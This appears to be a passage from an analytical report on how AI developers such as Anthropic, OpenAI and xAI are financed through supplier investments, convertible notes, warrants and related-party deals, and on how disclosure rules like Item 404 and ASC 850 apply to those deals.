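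### Credits, shares and warrants

An investor can pay for its stake with cloud credits, which are vouchers for its own computing. Suppose a cloud company receives $1 billion of shares for $1 billion of credits, and the developer must spend them at list prices. If other large customers pay 30% less than list, the credits buy computing that would otherwise cost $700 million. The cloud company gains $300 million on the day of the investment, and later invoices will not look too high because they use list prices. To detect the gain, an auditor would need to know the discount that other large customers get. Part of Microsoft's 2023 investment in OpenAI reportedly came as computing power, so an auditor would need the same information there.

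A supplier can also promise to buy shares when it wins an order. AMD, a chip company, agreed in July to buy up to $5.0 billion of Anthropic shares as part of a hardware supply contract, and its $2.5 billion purchase in the offering counted towards that. AMD and the six other suppliers that invested alongside the public paid the same price of $83 a share. Anthropic saved about $176 million because it paid no underwriting fee on their purchases. Any gain to AMD would be in the hardware price, so an auditor would compare that price with what AMD charges customers whose shares it has not promised to buy.

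A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a set price. A developer that gives its supplier a warrant is paying extra for computing, while a supplier that gives its customer one is granting a discount that does not appear in the rent. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus valued a warrant connected with one of its lessors at $1,128 million but did not name the issuer. Anthropic would hardly need to withhold its own name, so the warrant probably came from the lessor's side and lowered Anthropic's true cost.

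The holder of a warrant may receive it in stages. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a warrant from the cloud company Akamai that vests, or becomes usable, as payments are made. An auditor would need the warrant's value on the day the companies signed, because any later rise in the share price is not part of the price they agreed.

### The ownership caps

Amazon's agreement with Anthropic limits Amazon's ownership to 12%, and Google's agreement limits Google's to 14.99%. Anthropic projected in November that Amazon would own 14.7% after the offering, but because of how the cap works, Amazon had not broken the agreement.

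Amazon invested in 2023 and 2024 through convertible notes. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on the year. The $6.2 billion of notes that remained before the offering could convert into about 1.84 billion shares, at an average of $3.37 each, but Amazon's cap limits how many can convert at one time. At the offering, notes for about 293 million shares converted, and Amazon kept notes for the other 1.55 billion. These rollover notes pay no interest, and more of them convert at the end of each quarter if Amazon has room under its cap.

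The 12% cap probably uses a measure close to the prospectus's wider share count, which includes staff share options and other shares that Anthropic may have to issue, although it might instead exclude some of Amazon's shares. On the wider count, leaving out Amazon's own unconverted notes, Amazon held 11.7%. The cap does not seem to use shares in issue, because Amazon would already have owned 12.7% of those after the offering without the 293 million new shares, so no notes could have converted. Anyone checking the cap would need the contract's definition, since the same holding is above 12% on one count and below it on the other. Amazon ended up with 14.6% of the shares in issue because Anthropic enlarged the offering.

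The cap has cost Amazon little. At $83 a share, its rollover notes were a claim on about $128 billion of stock, although it had lent only about $5.2 billion for them. The notes rise in value with the share price as if Amazon owned the shares. Amazon cannot sell those shares or collect dividends on them until the notes convert, but it can make room under the cap for more notes to convert by selling some of the shares it already has.

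The notes also protect Amazon better than shares would if Anthropic did badly. They convert at the lowest of the offering price, the ten-day average market price and $3.37. If the market price fell to $2, Amazon would get more shares for the same loan. It could also wait until maturity, when Anthropic would owe it the original sum.

Anthropic can repay in cash, but Amazon may instead choose to deduct the amount from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Amazon could owe Anthropic a large amount, because it sells Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to its cloud customers and passes on the proceeds after taking a fee. EconoTimes reports that 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, about $14.6 billion in all.

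Set-off would make Amazon more likely to get its money back. If Anthropic were running out of cash, other lenders might be repaid only in part, while Amazon could recover its loan by keeping the money it owed Anthropic from sales of Claude. At $83 a share Amazon would rather convert the loan into shares, so the right of set-off has value mainly if Anthropic's shares collapse. As with Microsoft and OpenAI, an outsider could detect a set-off only from the full amounts each company owed the other.

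Each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon has chosen not to waive its 12% cap, so for now Anthropic does not need to enforce it against Amazon's wishes. If the cap still blocked some of the notes from converting at maturity, Amazon could waive it and take shares worth many times the loan repayment it would otherwise receive. A cap that the investor can remove gives others little protection. It may mainly serve the investor, since a larger stake can change how a company must account for an investment and can attract competition authorities.

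Google owned 13.4% after the offering, which left it more room under its cap, so it took all its new shares and did not need the note that its contract allows for any excess. Amazon's undrawn $15 billion has a similar provision. Anthropic can still receive the money, and any part that Amazon cannot hold as shares becomes an interest-free note.

Anthropic's voting structure, rather than either cap, keeps the suppliers from controlling the company. Both suppliers hold nonvoting shares. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the general vote, and the trust can elect most of the directors. If Amazon waived its cap, it would own more of Anthropic and still have almost no vote. The caps limit how many shares an investor holds at one time, but not the computing it sells, the prices it charges, the money it lends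 or the gain on its notes.

The stated governance limits also leave the suppliers' commercial power untouched. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The suppliers compete with Anthropic in AI, and could also learn about its plans from the computing it orders.

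### Why the companies make these deals

Anthropic needs more computing than it can easily buy. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion when it signed the April deal with Amazon. It competes for chips with some of the world's richest companies, which also own many of those chips. When it raised money in May, Anthropic said its supplier relationships would help it add computing at the pace its customers needed.

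Suppliers take a large risk when they build for one young customer. They must buy chips and construct data centres years before the customer has paid for them, and some have to borrow to do it. Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, shrinks by $34.9 billion if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. A minimum-spend commitment makes lenders more willing to back the project. Shares or warrants can also compensate a supplier for the risk that the customer fails.

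Finally, suppliers can lend at low interest. Amazon charged no interest on its notes, but it received the right to convert them into shares at $3.37 each, which turned out to be worth far more than interest would have been. When Amazon lent the money, neither company could have known that Anthropic would be worth over $1 trillion. An auditor should therefore judge the conversion price by what investors were paying in 2023 and 2024, not by Amazon's gain since then.

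### Circular financing

Critics call such deals circular because the investor's money can come back to it as sales. For example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in a developer, which then spends the money on that company's cloud. The cloud company reports $10 billion of new sales and also owns shares in the developer. If other investors take those sales as evidence of strong demand for AI, they may pay more for shares in both companies. The developer can then raise more money, and the cloud company can record a profit on its shares in the developer. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, of which $12.3 billion came from valuing its holdings more highly after a funding round.

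The documents support part of this charge. Amazon paired its investment with Anthropic's ten-year spending commitment, and each further step depends on computing capacity. Broadcom's notes are even more circular, because they can be used only to pay Broadcom's own rent. By Sean's calculation, the $110 billion from Anthropic is about 19% of the future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract in September. If Anthropic could not pay, Amazon would lose a large customer while its Anthropic shares and notes fell in value.

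Most of the money for Anthropic's compute contracts must come from sources other than its suppliers' investments. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the autumn and could provide $15 billion more, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). If Anthropic spent all $33 billion at Amazon, it would cover 30% of its minimum commitment there. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, more than the $9.9 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure. Some of that revenue came from the cloud companies themselves, which use Anthropic's models in their own products. Outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from its investors unless it reports those purchases separately from sales to the clouds' customers.

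If the cloud company in a circular deal pays a fair price for its $10 billion of shares and charges a fair price for the computing, neither side gains at the other's expense, but outsiders may mistake the supplier's own money for independent demand. Two unfair prices can also cancel out. Suppose the cloud company pays $10 billion for shares worth $9 billion, then charges $11 billion for computing worth $10 billion. Neither side gains overall, but the developer looks more valuable and the cloud company reports higher sales than it would at fair prices. An auditor who tested only the computing price would report a $1 billion benefit to the investor, and one who tested only the share price would report a $1 billion subsidy to the developer.

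The suppliers' $26.0 billion purchase in November is harder to inflate this way, because they paid the public price. But they had agreed to buy at whatever price the offering set, and they supplied about a fifth of the $119.5 billion raised. Their promise may have reassured other buyers, or simply shown that companies with a close view of Anthropic's orders expected it to do well. We can't tell which from the public price, because it already includes any effect the promise had.

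## How can data deals and insiders' other companies carry value?

An overpriced contract can also enrich an executive who owns part of the partner, meaning the company on the other side of the deal.

As with Amazon and Google, any stake in the developer reduces the gain:

**Insider's gain per dollar overpaid = share of the partner − share of the developer**

If a chief executive owns 25% of a supplier and 10% of the developer, each dollar the developer overpays the supplier adds 25 cents to the executive's supplier stake and takes 10 cents from the developer stake, for a net gain of 15 cents. If the executive owned none of the developer, the gain would be the full 25 cents. A chief executive without equity in the developer has less reason to put its profits ahead of its mission, but also less reason to resist an overpriced contract.

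### Sam Altman's outside investments

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has no direct equity in the company but owns stakes in many others. Wallstreetcn's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation puts the number at more than 80. At least ten companies in which he had invested heavily had reached agreements with OpenAI or were negotiating with it. The article is secondhand, so its figures need checking against the contracts. A shorter summary, Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment* (2026), covers two proposals that Altman made.

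| Company | Altman's tie | Dealing with OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | Major investor, chairman from 2015 | Right to buy electricity | Signed |
| Helion | As above | Investment of about $500 million | Proposed, and OpenAI refused |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | Early investor | Chip purchases | Signed |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing research) | Major investor | Partnership | Signed |
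| Reddit (online forums) | Shareholder | Access to users' posts | Signed |
| Stoke Space (rockets) | Stake held by family office | OpenAI's involvement in the company | Proposed |

Wallstreetcn reports that Cerebras won its order from OpenAI while OpenAI was looking for alternatives to Nvidia's chips, and that the order helped Cerebras list its shares. Altman's stake in Cerebras rose more than sixfold in about half a year. His stake in Retro was worth $258 million in December 2025. Neither figure shows that OpenAI paid too much, because both companies could have become more valuable while charging a fair price.

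### Helion

Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015, shortly before co-founding OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). In 2021 he put in $375 million of a $500 million funding round, Business Insider reports. Helion had not sold any fusion power by the summer of 2026.

OpenAI and Helion were discussing an electricity deal by June 2024. Axios (2024) relayed the Journal's report that Altman had recused himself from the talks. Wallstreetcn dates a non-binding purchase agreement to 2024. The Shopifreaks summary describes a right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035, about the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. OpenAI may lose little if the power never arrives, since it apparently has no duty to buy. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, nonetheless questioned the agreement in court because fusion is so speculative. Microsoft signed its own agreement in 2023 to buy Helion's power, according to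 The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*. That is some evidence that a large buyer could want the power without Altman running it, although Microsoft was also OpenAI's biggest investor.

The proposed $500 million investment raises a question about price because it would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its earlier valuation. In June 2026, Helion (2026) announced that it had raised $465 million at a $15.5 billion valuation, in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital.

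At a $35 billion valuation, OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of Helion. The same stake would have been worth about $221 million at the June valuation, so OpenAI would have overpaid by about $279 million. Wallstreetcn puts Altman's stake at $4.1 billion or more after the June round, which implies that he owned about 26% of Helion. About $74 million of the overpayment would then have gone to him. The $35 billion valuation would also have raised the paper value of his stake to around $9 billion, though he could not necessarily have sold it at that price.

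The June valuation is an imperfect test. Investors knew by then that OpenAI had rights to Helion's power, which may have raised the price they would pay. Thrive had also invested in OpenAI, so it already had a tie to Altman, though several new investors joined it in the round. OpenAI refused the proposal, so the $279 million measures what the company avoided.

### The inquiries and the defence

The US House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on 8 May as part of an investigation into whether executives use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies in which they hold an interest. The letter cites reports that OpenAI's board knew little about Altman's investments when it removed him in 2023, and that some staff avoided an internal chat channel about the Helion proposal because they feared their messages might end up in court. The committee asked for a briefing from OpenAI's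 chief legal officer or another relevant officer by 22 May, along with documents on conflicts of interest going back to 2015. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that the committee had demanded testimony from Altman, but the letter contains no such demand.

A few days later, a group of Republican state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales. The Decoder names six states: Florida, Montana, Nebraska, Iowa, West Virginia and Louisiana. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) counts ten signatories, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen. The attorneys general wanted the SEC to check that OpenAI's filings disclose executives' conflicts and dealings. They argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of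 the shares, because funds that track an index must buy whatever the index adds.

According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*, the attorneys general also wrote that Altman's lack of direct equity left his interests only partly aligned with OpenAI's financial performance. The formula above supports that point for any supplier in which Altman owns a stake. Their charge that Altman has a history of self-dealing is harder to assess. Both letters rely at least partly on the same press reports, so they add political pressure but not independent confirmation.

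OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified in court that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his outside ties and had recused himself from the Helion discussions. OpenAI has an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts, and Altman left Helion's board before the later electricity talks. OpenAI turned down the investment, which suggests that someone inside the company could refuse Altman. However, Taylor joined the board after Altman's removal, so his testimony does little to address the earlier directors' complaint.

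Even strict recusal has limits. If Altman proposed the investment and then recused himself, his colleagues still had to judge an idea they knew came from their chief executive. Some of them may have had ties of their own. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disclosed at the Musk trial that he held stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. He also held OpenAI shares worth nearly $30 billion, about 3.5% of the company at its valuation during the trial. An overpriced deal would therefore cost Brockman money unless he owned a larger percentage of the partner than of OpenAI. The House committee's letter does not give the size of his outside stakes, so an auditor would have to obtain them to determine whether he would gain or lose.

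Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury found against Musk in May, but the verdict did not settle whether any contract with Altman's companies was fairly priced. Neither the House committee nor the SEC appears to have announced a result. OpenAI has also made promises to California's attorney general about conflicts of interest.

### One owner on both sides: X, xAI, SpaceX and Tesla

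Elon Musk's companies present a different problem, because Musk has controlled the AI developer, its main source of data, and some of its suppliers and customers. The developer, xAI, makes the Grok models. In March 2025 it bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Musk also runs Tesla, the carmaker, and owns about 20% of it.

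These companies have no counterpart to OpenAI's old profit cap, so the people at risk from a mispriced contract are mainly the other shareholders. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its share sale, lists the payments:

| Seller and buyer | 2024 | 2025 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla to SpaceX | $4 million | $147 million | $4 million |
| Tesla to xAI | $191 million | $506 million | $303 million |
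| xAI to Tesla | none listed | $2 million | $1 million |
| X to Tesla (advertising) | $0.5 million | $4 million | $0.1 million |
| Valor to xAI (chip leases) | none listed | $885 million | $1,917 million |

Electrek (2026) highlighted the jump in SpaceX's own purchases from Tesla. Most of the increase came from $131 million of Cybertrucks, Tesla's pickup trucks, bought at the manufacturer's suggested retail price. A public list price is better evidence of a fair price than most related-party deals offer, but a buyer spending $131 million might expect a discount, and 10% off would have been worth $13 million.

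xAI's purchases were mainly Megapacks, the large batteries that help to power its data centres. SpaceX states that its own agreements with Tesla are on terms at least as good as unconnected companies could generally get. The prospectus does not attach that assurance to xAI's agreements, although xAI spent more than three times as much in 2025. Tesla sells Megapacks to other customers, so an auditor with access to its sales records could compare prices.

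Musk would lose money if Tesla overcharged SpaceX. Leaving out unvested awards and options, he would own about 40% of SpaceX's shares after the offering, compared with 20% of Tesla's. He would therefore gain 20 cents through Tesla and lose 40 cents through SpaceX for each dollar SpaceX overpaid, and gain a net 20 cents for each dollar Tesla undercharged. This gives Tesla's other shareholders more reason to worry about these sales than SpaceX's. The same reasoning applies to two planned joint projects, Macrohard and the Terafab chip factory. Electrek reported in May that the companies had not yet settled the financial terms or who would own any inventions.

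### The chip leases from a director's firm

The largest payments in the table go to Valor Equity Partners, whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. xAI's subsidiary leases computing equipment from Valor under three contracts, with payments totaling $20.2 billion. Valor's funds own about 4% of SpaceX's shares, so through that stake they would bear only about 4 cents of each dollar overcharged. Gracias's personal share of the lease income is not public.

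The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links* (2026) reports that SpaceX treats some of the leases as "failed sale-leasebacks". In a sale-leaseback, a company sells equipment and then rents it back. If accounting rules do not count the transaction as a sale, the company keeps the equipment on its books and records the money it received as a loan.

That treatment gives outsiders enough information to estimate a price, which is rare. SpaceX recorded a debt of $5,365 million for the second lease, against total payments of $6,633 million. If the lease runs for five years, as the third one does, with equal monthly payments, the interest rate is about 8.7%. SpaceX seems to have made large payments early in the leases, which would make the true rate higher.

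Whether 8.7% is fair depends on whether the lender was judging xAI or SpaceX as the borrower. When xAI signed the second lease in January 2026, it was still a separate company with secured notes outstanding at 12.5%, so Valor's rate looks low by comparison. But SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the lease payments, and SpaceX borrowed $20 billion from banks in March at no more than 1.75 percentage points above a standard market rate. Valor's rate looks high next to that loan, although a short bank loan carries less risk than five years of finance for chips that may lose value quickly. The third lease deserves more scrutiny because the companies signed it in April, after the merger, when SpaceX could already borrow at the lower rate.

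SpaceX said in its prospectus that it would adopt a written policy, in connection with the offering, for its audit committee to review related-party transactions. Any member with an interest in a deal would have to stay out of the decision. All three Valor leases came before that policy. SpaceX's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, drew attention to the related-party transactions in its report and approved the accounts, but an audit opinion on the accounts as a whole does not certify that each price was arm's-length.

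### When one of the companies buys the other

A merger between two companies with the same controlling owner also has a price, because the companies must decide how many shares of one are worth a share of the other. SpaceX gave 0.1433 of a share for each xAI share, or $75.46 in cash to eligible staff who preferred it, which implies a price of about $527 per SpaceX share. SpaceX issued 443.4 million shares and paid $2.9 billion in cash, for a total price of about $236 billion.

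Investors had bought $13.5 billion of xAI's preferred shares at the same $75.46 by the end of 2025, which supports the xAI side of the ratio. An auditor would also need an outside price for SpaceX's shares in early 2026. Adjusted for a later share split, SpaceX valued its shares at $37 in May 2025, and the merger valued them at about $105. The higher price helped SpaceX's existing shareholders because the company had to issue fewer shares to buy xAI.

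If the companies had overvalued xAI by 10%, its owners would have received about $24 billion too much. Musk would have gained only if he owned a larger percentage of xAI than of SpaceX. With equal percentages, his gain as an xAI owner would have equaled his loss as a SpaceX owner, and value would have moved only between the other shareholders.

Mergers can also change the terms of older contracts. xAI had given an unnamed customer warrants that vested in proportion to the customer's payments. When SpaceX bought xAI, all the warrants became SpaceX shares at once, including those the customer had not yet earned. An auditor who looked only at the original contract would underestimate what the customer received for its business.

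### What a data deal sells

AI developers need large amounts of text, images and other material to train their models, and recent material so that their products can answer questions about current events. A data deal usually gives the buyer access for a limited period. X's licences, for example, let customers search and analyse its past and future posts. Some customers pay a fixed monthly fee, while others pay a percentage of the sales they make using the data, sometimes with a guaranteed minimum.

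Sellers have good reason to keep these prices private, because the next customer could use them in negotiations. Data sales can also be too small to appear separately in a large company's accounts. SpaceX reports that X's data licensing revenue rose by $90 million in 2024 and $88 million in 2025. The 2025 total was therefore at least $178 million, but that is only about 1% of SpaceX's sales. SpaceX gives no price for any individual licence.

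Comparables are also scarce because a licence's value depends on what the buyer may do with the material. A right to train models on ten years of posts is worth more than a right to display today's posts, and an exclusive licence is worth still more because the seller gives up every other customer. The seller's costs are almost no guide to a fair price, since it can license the same posts to many customers at little extra cost.

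Reddit's deal with OpenAI, announced in May 2024, shows how these problems combine. OpenAI got access to Reddit's posts and comments, including new ones as they appeared. In return, Reddit got AI features built on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI agreed to advertise on Reddit. Neither company published a price. OpenAI disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it.

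The closest comparison is probably Google's licence with Reddit, which Reuters had reported three months earlier at about $60 million a year. The seller is the same and the data is similar, but an auditor could not simply apply the $60 million to OpenAI, because Google may have wanted the posts for its search engine as well as for training, and OpenAI paid partly in services.

Payment in kind can make an expensive deal look cheap. Suppose an independent buyer would pay $70 million a year for a company's data. A developer pays $60 million in cash, provides $25 million of AI services at list prices, and buys $15 million of advertising that it would not otherwise have bought. On cash alone, the developer seems to have saved $10 million. With the services and advertising included, it has paid $100 million, or $30 million too much. If other large customers get the same AI services for $15 million,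 the overpayment falls to $20 million. The auditor therefore needs an arm's-length price for each part of the exchange and an estimate of how much of the advertising the developer would have bought anyway.

The same difficulty arises when the developer provides the valuable part. If OpenAI built a specialised model for Retro Biosciences at a discounted price, Retro's shareholders would gain the difference between that price and what another drug company would have paid. The terms of the partnership are not public.

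### The price xAI paid for X's data

xAI had a clear use for X's posts in training Grok and answering questions about the news. Before the companies merged, a low price would have moved value from X's shareholders to xAI's. X's lenders would also have lost some protection, because X would have had less income with which to repay them.

The mergers removed the price xAI paid X from the published accounts. SpaceX, xAI and X had the same controlling owner, so accounting rules let SpaceX present them as if they had always been one company. Dealings between them cancel out in those accounts, and SpaceX does not provide separate statements for xAI or X. Investors can still see that X earned money from outside customers.

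One other sign of value passing between X and xAI is that X held 250 million xAI preferred shares, from a series first sold at $1 each. By the end of 2024 xAI had sold later preferred shares at $21.65, and at that price X's shares would have been worth about $5.4 billion. SpaceX does not describe the shares as payment for data, and X may have bought them with cash. If X did accept some of them as payment for its data, an auditor would value those shares as of the day of the deal.

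An auditor with access to X's contracts would have better evidence about a data deal than outsiders usually get. When a licence includes both old and new posts, X divides the price using what customers pay for each separately, so it must keep records of such sales. The auditor could compare those customers' deals with xAI's, adjusting for any wider rights that xAI had. One such customer, Valor, paid X about $1 million a year for automated access to the platform.

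### How an announcement can enrich an insider

An insider can gain from a contract even when the developer pays exactly the right price. A young company becomes more attractive to investors once a well-known customer signs up, so its valuation rises:

**Insider's gain = share of the partner × rise in its value caused by the deal**

A deal can enrich an insider even if nobody overpays. Helion used its agreement with OpenAI to attract other investors, according to the Shopifreaks summary, and Wallstreetcn reports that the June round doubled the value of Altman's stake to at least $4.1 billion, a gain of about $2 billion. OpenAI's agreement cannot account for all of that gain. Fortune reported in February that Helion had passed a technical milestone, and investors were looking for ways to meet the growing demand for electricity. If the agreement caused a tenth of the rise, Altman gained about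 $200 million from it.

Listed companies are easier to study because their share prices change within minutes of an announcement. Suppose an insider owns $1 billion of shares in a data company. The company's share price rises 10% on the day it announces a deal with a developer, while similar companies' prices rise 2%. The deal probably accounts for about 8 percentage points of the rise, or $80 million of the insider's gain. Economists call this comparison an event study. It works badly if other news comes out on the same day or if investors already expected the deal.

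The developer's own accounts would show no loss in either case. An auditor should still ask whether the developer could have charged for the boost it gave its partner. Suppliers sometimes pay for a famous customer, as Akamai did when it gave Anthropic a warrant that grows with Anthropic's payments. If an unrelated developer would have received a warrant like that from Helion or Cerebras, and OpenAI accepted less because of Altman's stake, then the missing warrant is a leak and the auditor can estimate its value. If no developer would have received one, OpenAI lost nothing on the contract's terms. Altman would still have a personal reason to prefer Helion to a rival power company, and OpenAI could lose from that choice even if Helion charged a fair price.

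## Who counts as a related party, and what must be published?

The public learns about a contract such as OpenAI's agreement with Helion only if someone leaks it or a rule requires its disclosure. Most disclosure rules apply to related parties, but they define the term differently, so one rule may cover a contract with a chief executive's company while another does not.

The table compares six regimes. ASC 850 is the US accounting standard on related parties, and IAS 24 is its counterpart in the international standards that most other countries use. Item 404 is part of the SEC's disclosure rules for companies that sell shares to the US public. Larger US nonprofits file Form 990 every year, and section 4958 of the tax code taxes insiders who take too much from a nonprofit. Hong Kong's stock exchange has its own rules on deals with "connected persons".

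| Regime | People and firms covered | Size threshold | What becomes public | Who checks | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASC 850 | Managers, affiliates, holders of over 10% of votes, others with significant influence | Material deals | Relationship, amounts, balances owed | Outside auditor | Nonvoting holders without significant influence |
| IAS 24 | Key managers, group companies, holders with control or significant influence | Material deals | Same, plus commitments | Outside auditor | Firms that a manager influences but does not control |
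| Item 404 | Directors, executives, holders of over 5% of a voting class, their families | $120,000 | Names, nature of the interest, amounts | SEC staff, in selective reviews | Nonvoting holders, and loans from large holders |
| Form 990, Schedules L and R | Insiders, large donors, families, firms they own over 35% of, related organisations | Generally $100,000 a year for business dealings | Names, amounts, type of deal | Tax authority (IRS) | Most deals by a company the nonprofit owns |
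| Section 4958 | People with substantial influence, families, firms they own over 35% of | None | Excess benefits, on Schedule L | IRS | Fairly priced deals, and firms at or below 35% |
| Hong Kong, Chapter 14A | Directors, holders of 10% of votes, their associates | 0.1% of the company's size | Terms, pricing basis, yearly caps | Independent directors, auditor, often shareholders | Holders with under 10% of votes |

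The size thresholds rarely matter for compute contracts, which run to billions of dollars. The definitions in the second column decide most cases.

### What Item 404 makes public

Item 404 applies to any deal above $120,000 in which a related person has a direct or indirect material interest. eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* requires the company to name the person, describe the interest, and give the approximate dollar value of both the deal and the interest. For contracts with periodic payments, the company must include every payment still due in the total, so a ten-year minimum-spend commitment would appear in full.

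The value of the interest does not depend on profit or loss. If an executive owned 20% of a supplier that won a $100 million order, the interest would be $20 million, even if the supplier charged a fair price and made no profit. Readers learn the size of the contract but have no arm's-length price to compare it with.

Item 404 does require an explanation of the price when a company acquires assets from a promoter (broadly, a founder or organiser). If the company had a promoter in the past five fiscal years, its Form S-1 must state how it set the price of those assets. It must also give the promoter's own cost if the promoter bought them within two years before transferring them to the company. An auditor would want the same information about every supplier.

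Indirect interests can be remote. Cooley's *New SEC interps regarding Reg S-K, Item 404, Transactions with Related Persons* describes a lease from an unconnected landlord, who pays a related person a commission for negotiating it. The commission is below $120,000, but it depends on the value of the lease, so the person has an interest in the whole lease. An executive who took a fee for arranging a data-centre lease would be in the same position.

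The SEC enforces the rule. Securities Law Blog's *Related Party Transactions* mentions several proceedings over missing disclosures, including one against the ride-hailing company Lyft. Lyft paid $10 million in 2023 for not disclosing a director's financial role in a large private sale of its shares before it went public.

A seat on the partner's board does not count as an interest by itself, and neither does a stake of less than 10% in a corporation. The 10% threshold applies to the combined stakes of all the developer's related persons. If Sam Altman and Greg Brockman both owned shares in a supplier to OpenAI, OpenAI would have to add their stakes to those of other directors, executives and relatives.

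OpenAI will have to apply these rules when it publishes a prospectus, which must cover the last three fiscal years. A prospectus whose last fiscal year was 2026 would go back to January 2024. It would include the Helion agreement if Wallstreetcn has dated it correctly. Altman's estimated 26% stake in Helion is well above the 10% threshold. The $500 million investment that OpenAI refused would probably not appear, because Item 404 covers only actual deals and current proposals.

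The company must also describe how it reviews such deals and identify any that skipped the review. Under a separate rule, Item 407, it must describe, by category, any other ties the board considered when deciding that a director is independent (eCFR). Some ties too small for Item 404 therefore still become public, though without a dollar figure.

### The voting-share gap

Item 404 counts a shareholder as a related party if they own "more than 5% of any class of the issuer's voting securities", according to Securities Lawyer 101. The SEC defines voting securities as those whose holders can currently vote to elect directors.

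Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after its listing, all in Class N shares. Anthropic described Class N holders as "primarily strategic business partners" and gave them the same rights as ordinary Class A shareholders, except on voting and conversion. Neither company's stake makes it a related person, despite the size of its cloud contract.

The conversion terms don't change this. SEC rules generally treat people as owners of any voting shares they have a right to acquire within 60 days. Class N shares generally become Class A shares only on a sale or transfer to an unaffiliated third party, so the buyer gets the votes instead of Amazon.

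The same test also covers holders that have votes but no economic interest. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds all the Class T shares, which elect most of the directors but carry no economic rights, such as dividends. The founders' company holds the single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the general vote and also carries no economic rights. As worded, Item 404 covers the trust but not Amazon, whose shares and notes were worth about $289 billion at the offering price.

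If Amazon had votes, its cloud contract would fall under Item 404. Its convertible notes, the source of most of its gain, could still stay out of the related-party section, because the eCFR text exempts any debt transaction with a large shareholder. Mondaq's *Related Party Disclosures*, a summary of the SEC's 2006 rules, includes the same exemption, so the exemption is not new.

Cape Fear Advisors concluded that the largest relationships in Anthropic's prospectus appear outside the sections meant to show related parties. Anthropic did disclose the minimum commitments, ownership caps and financing elsewhere in the document, and in some respects it disclosed more than Item 404 would have required.

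The gap matters more for who reviews the deals. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, requires a company's audit committee or another independent group of directors to review related-party transactions, as defined by Item 404. Anthropic's directors may well review the Amazon contract anyway, but this Nasdaq rule doesn't require them to.

OpenAI may have a similar gap when it lists. Its nonprofit alone appoints the directors, so Microsoft's 27% stake might not count as voting securities, depending on what those shares let it vote on. OpenAI's accounts seem to use a wider definition of related party. Wallstreetcn reports that they attribute 45% of first-quarter spending to related parties, which would be hard to reach without counting Microsoft.

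### Does "significant influence" close the gap?

The wider test comes from ASC 850, which defines a principal owner as someone with "more than 10 percent of the voting interests". That definition excludes Amazon and Google. However, the standard's list of related parties also includes anyone, with or without votes, who can significantly influence a company's management or operating policies, to the point that the company "might be prevented from fully pursuing its own separate interests".

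Besides votes, accountants look for signs of significant influence such as a board seat, a role in making policy, large transactions between the two companies, and one company's dependence on the other's technology. Anthropic has large transactions with Amazon and relies on its chips and data centres. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) adds that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing, which delivery milestones unlock payments, and what happens if it does not pay its rent.

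There is also a good case against counting these suppliers as related parties. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Anthropic buys from several rival cloud providers, which limits what any one of them can demand. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' shares carry a majority of the vote for the other three. IAS 24, the international standard, states that a supplier is not a related party merely because a company depends on it economically.

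So the wording could close the gap only if Anthropic decides that a supplier has this degree of influence and its auditor agrees. Outsiders can check whether a shareholder has 10% of the votes, but they can't check a judgment about influence without seeing how the companies deal with each other.

Amazon's accounts from before the listing are weak evidence that it believed it had no significant influence over Anthropic. An investor with significant influence over a company usually records a share of that company's profits and losses, but Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon instead valued its Anthropic preferred shares at the last observable price. The evidence is weak because preferred shares often fall outside the profit-and-loss method anyway. Class N is common stock, so Amazon will now have to address more directly whether it has significant influence.

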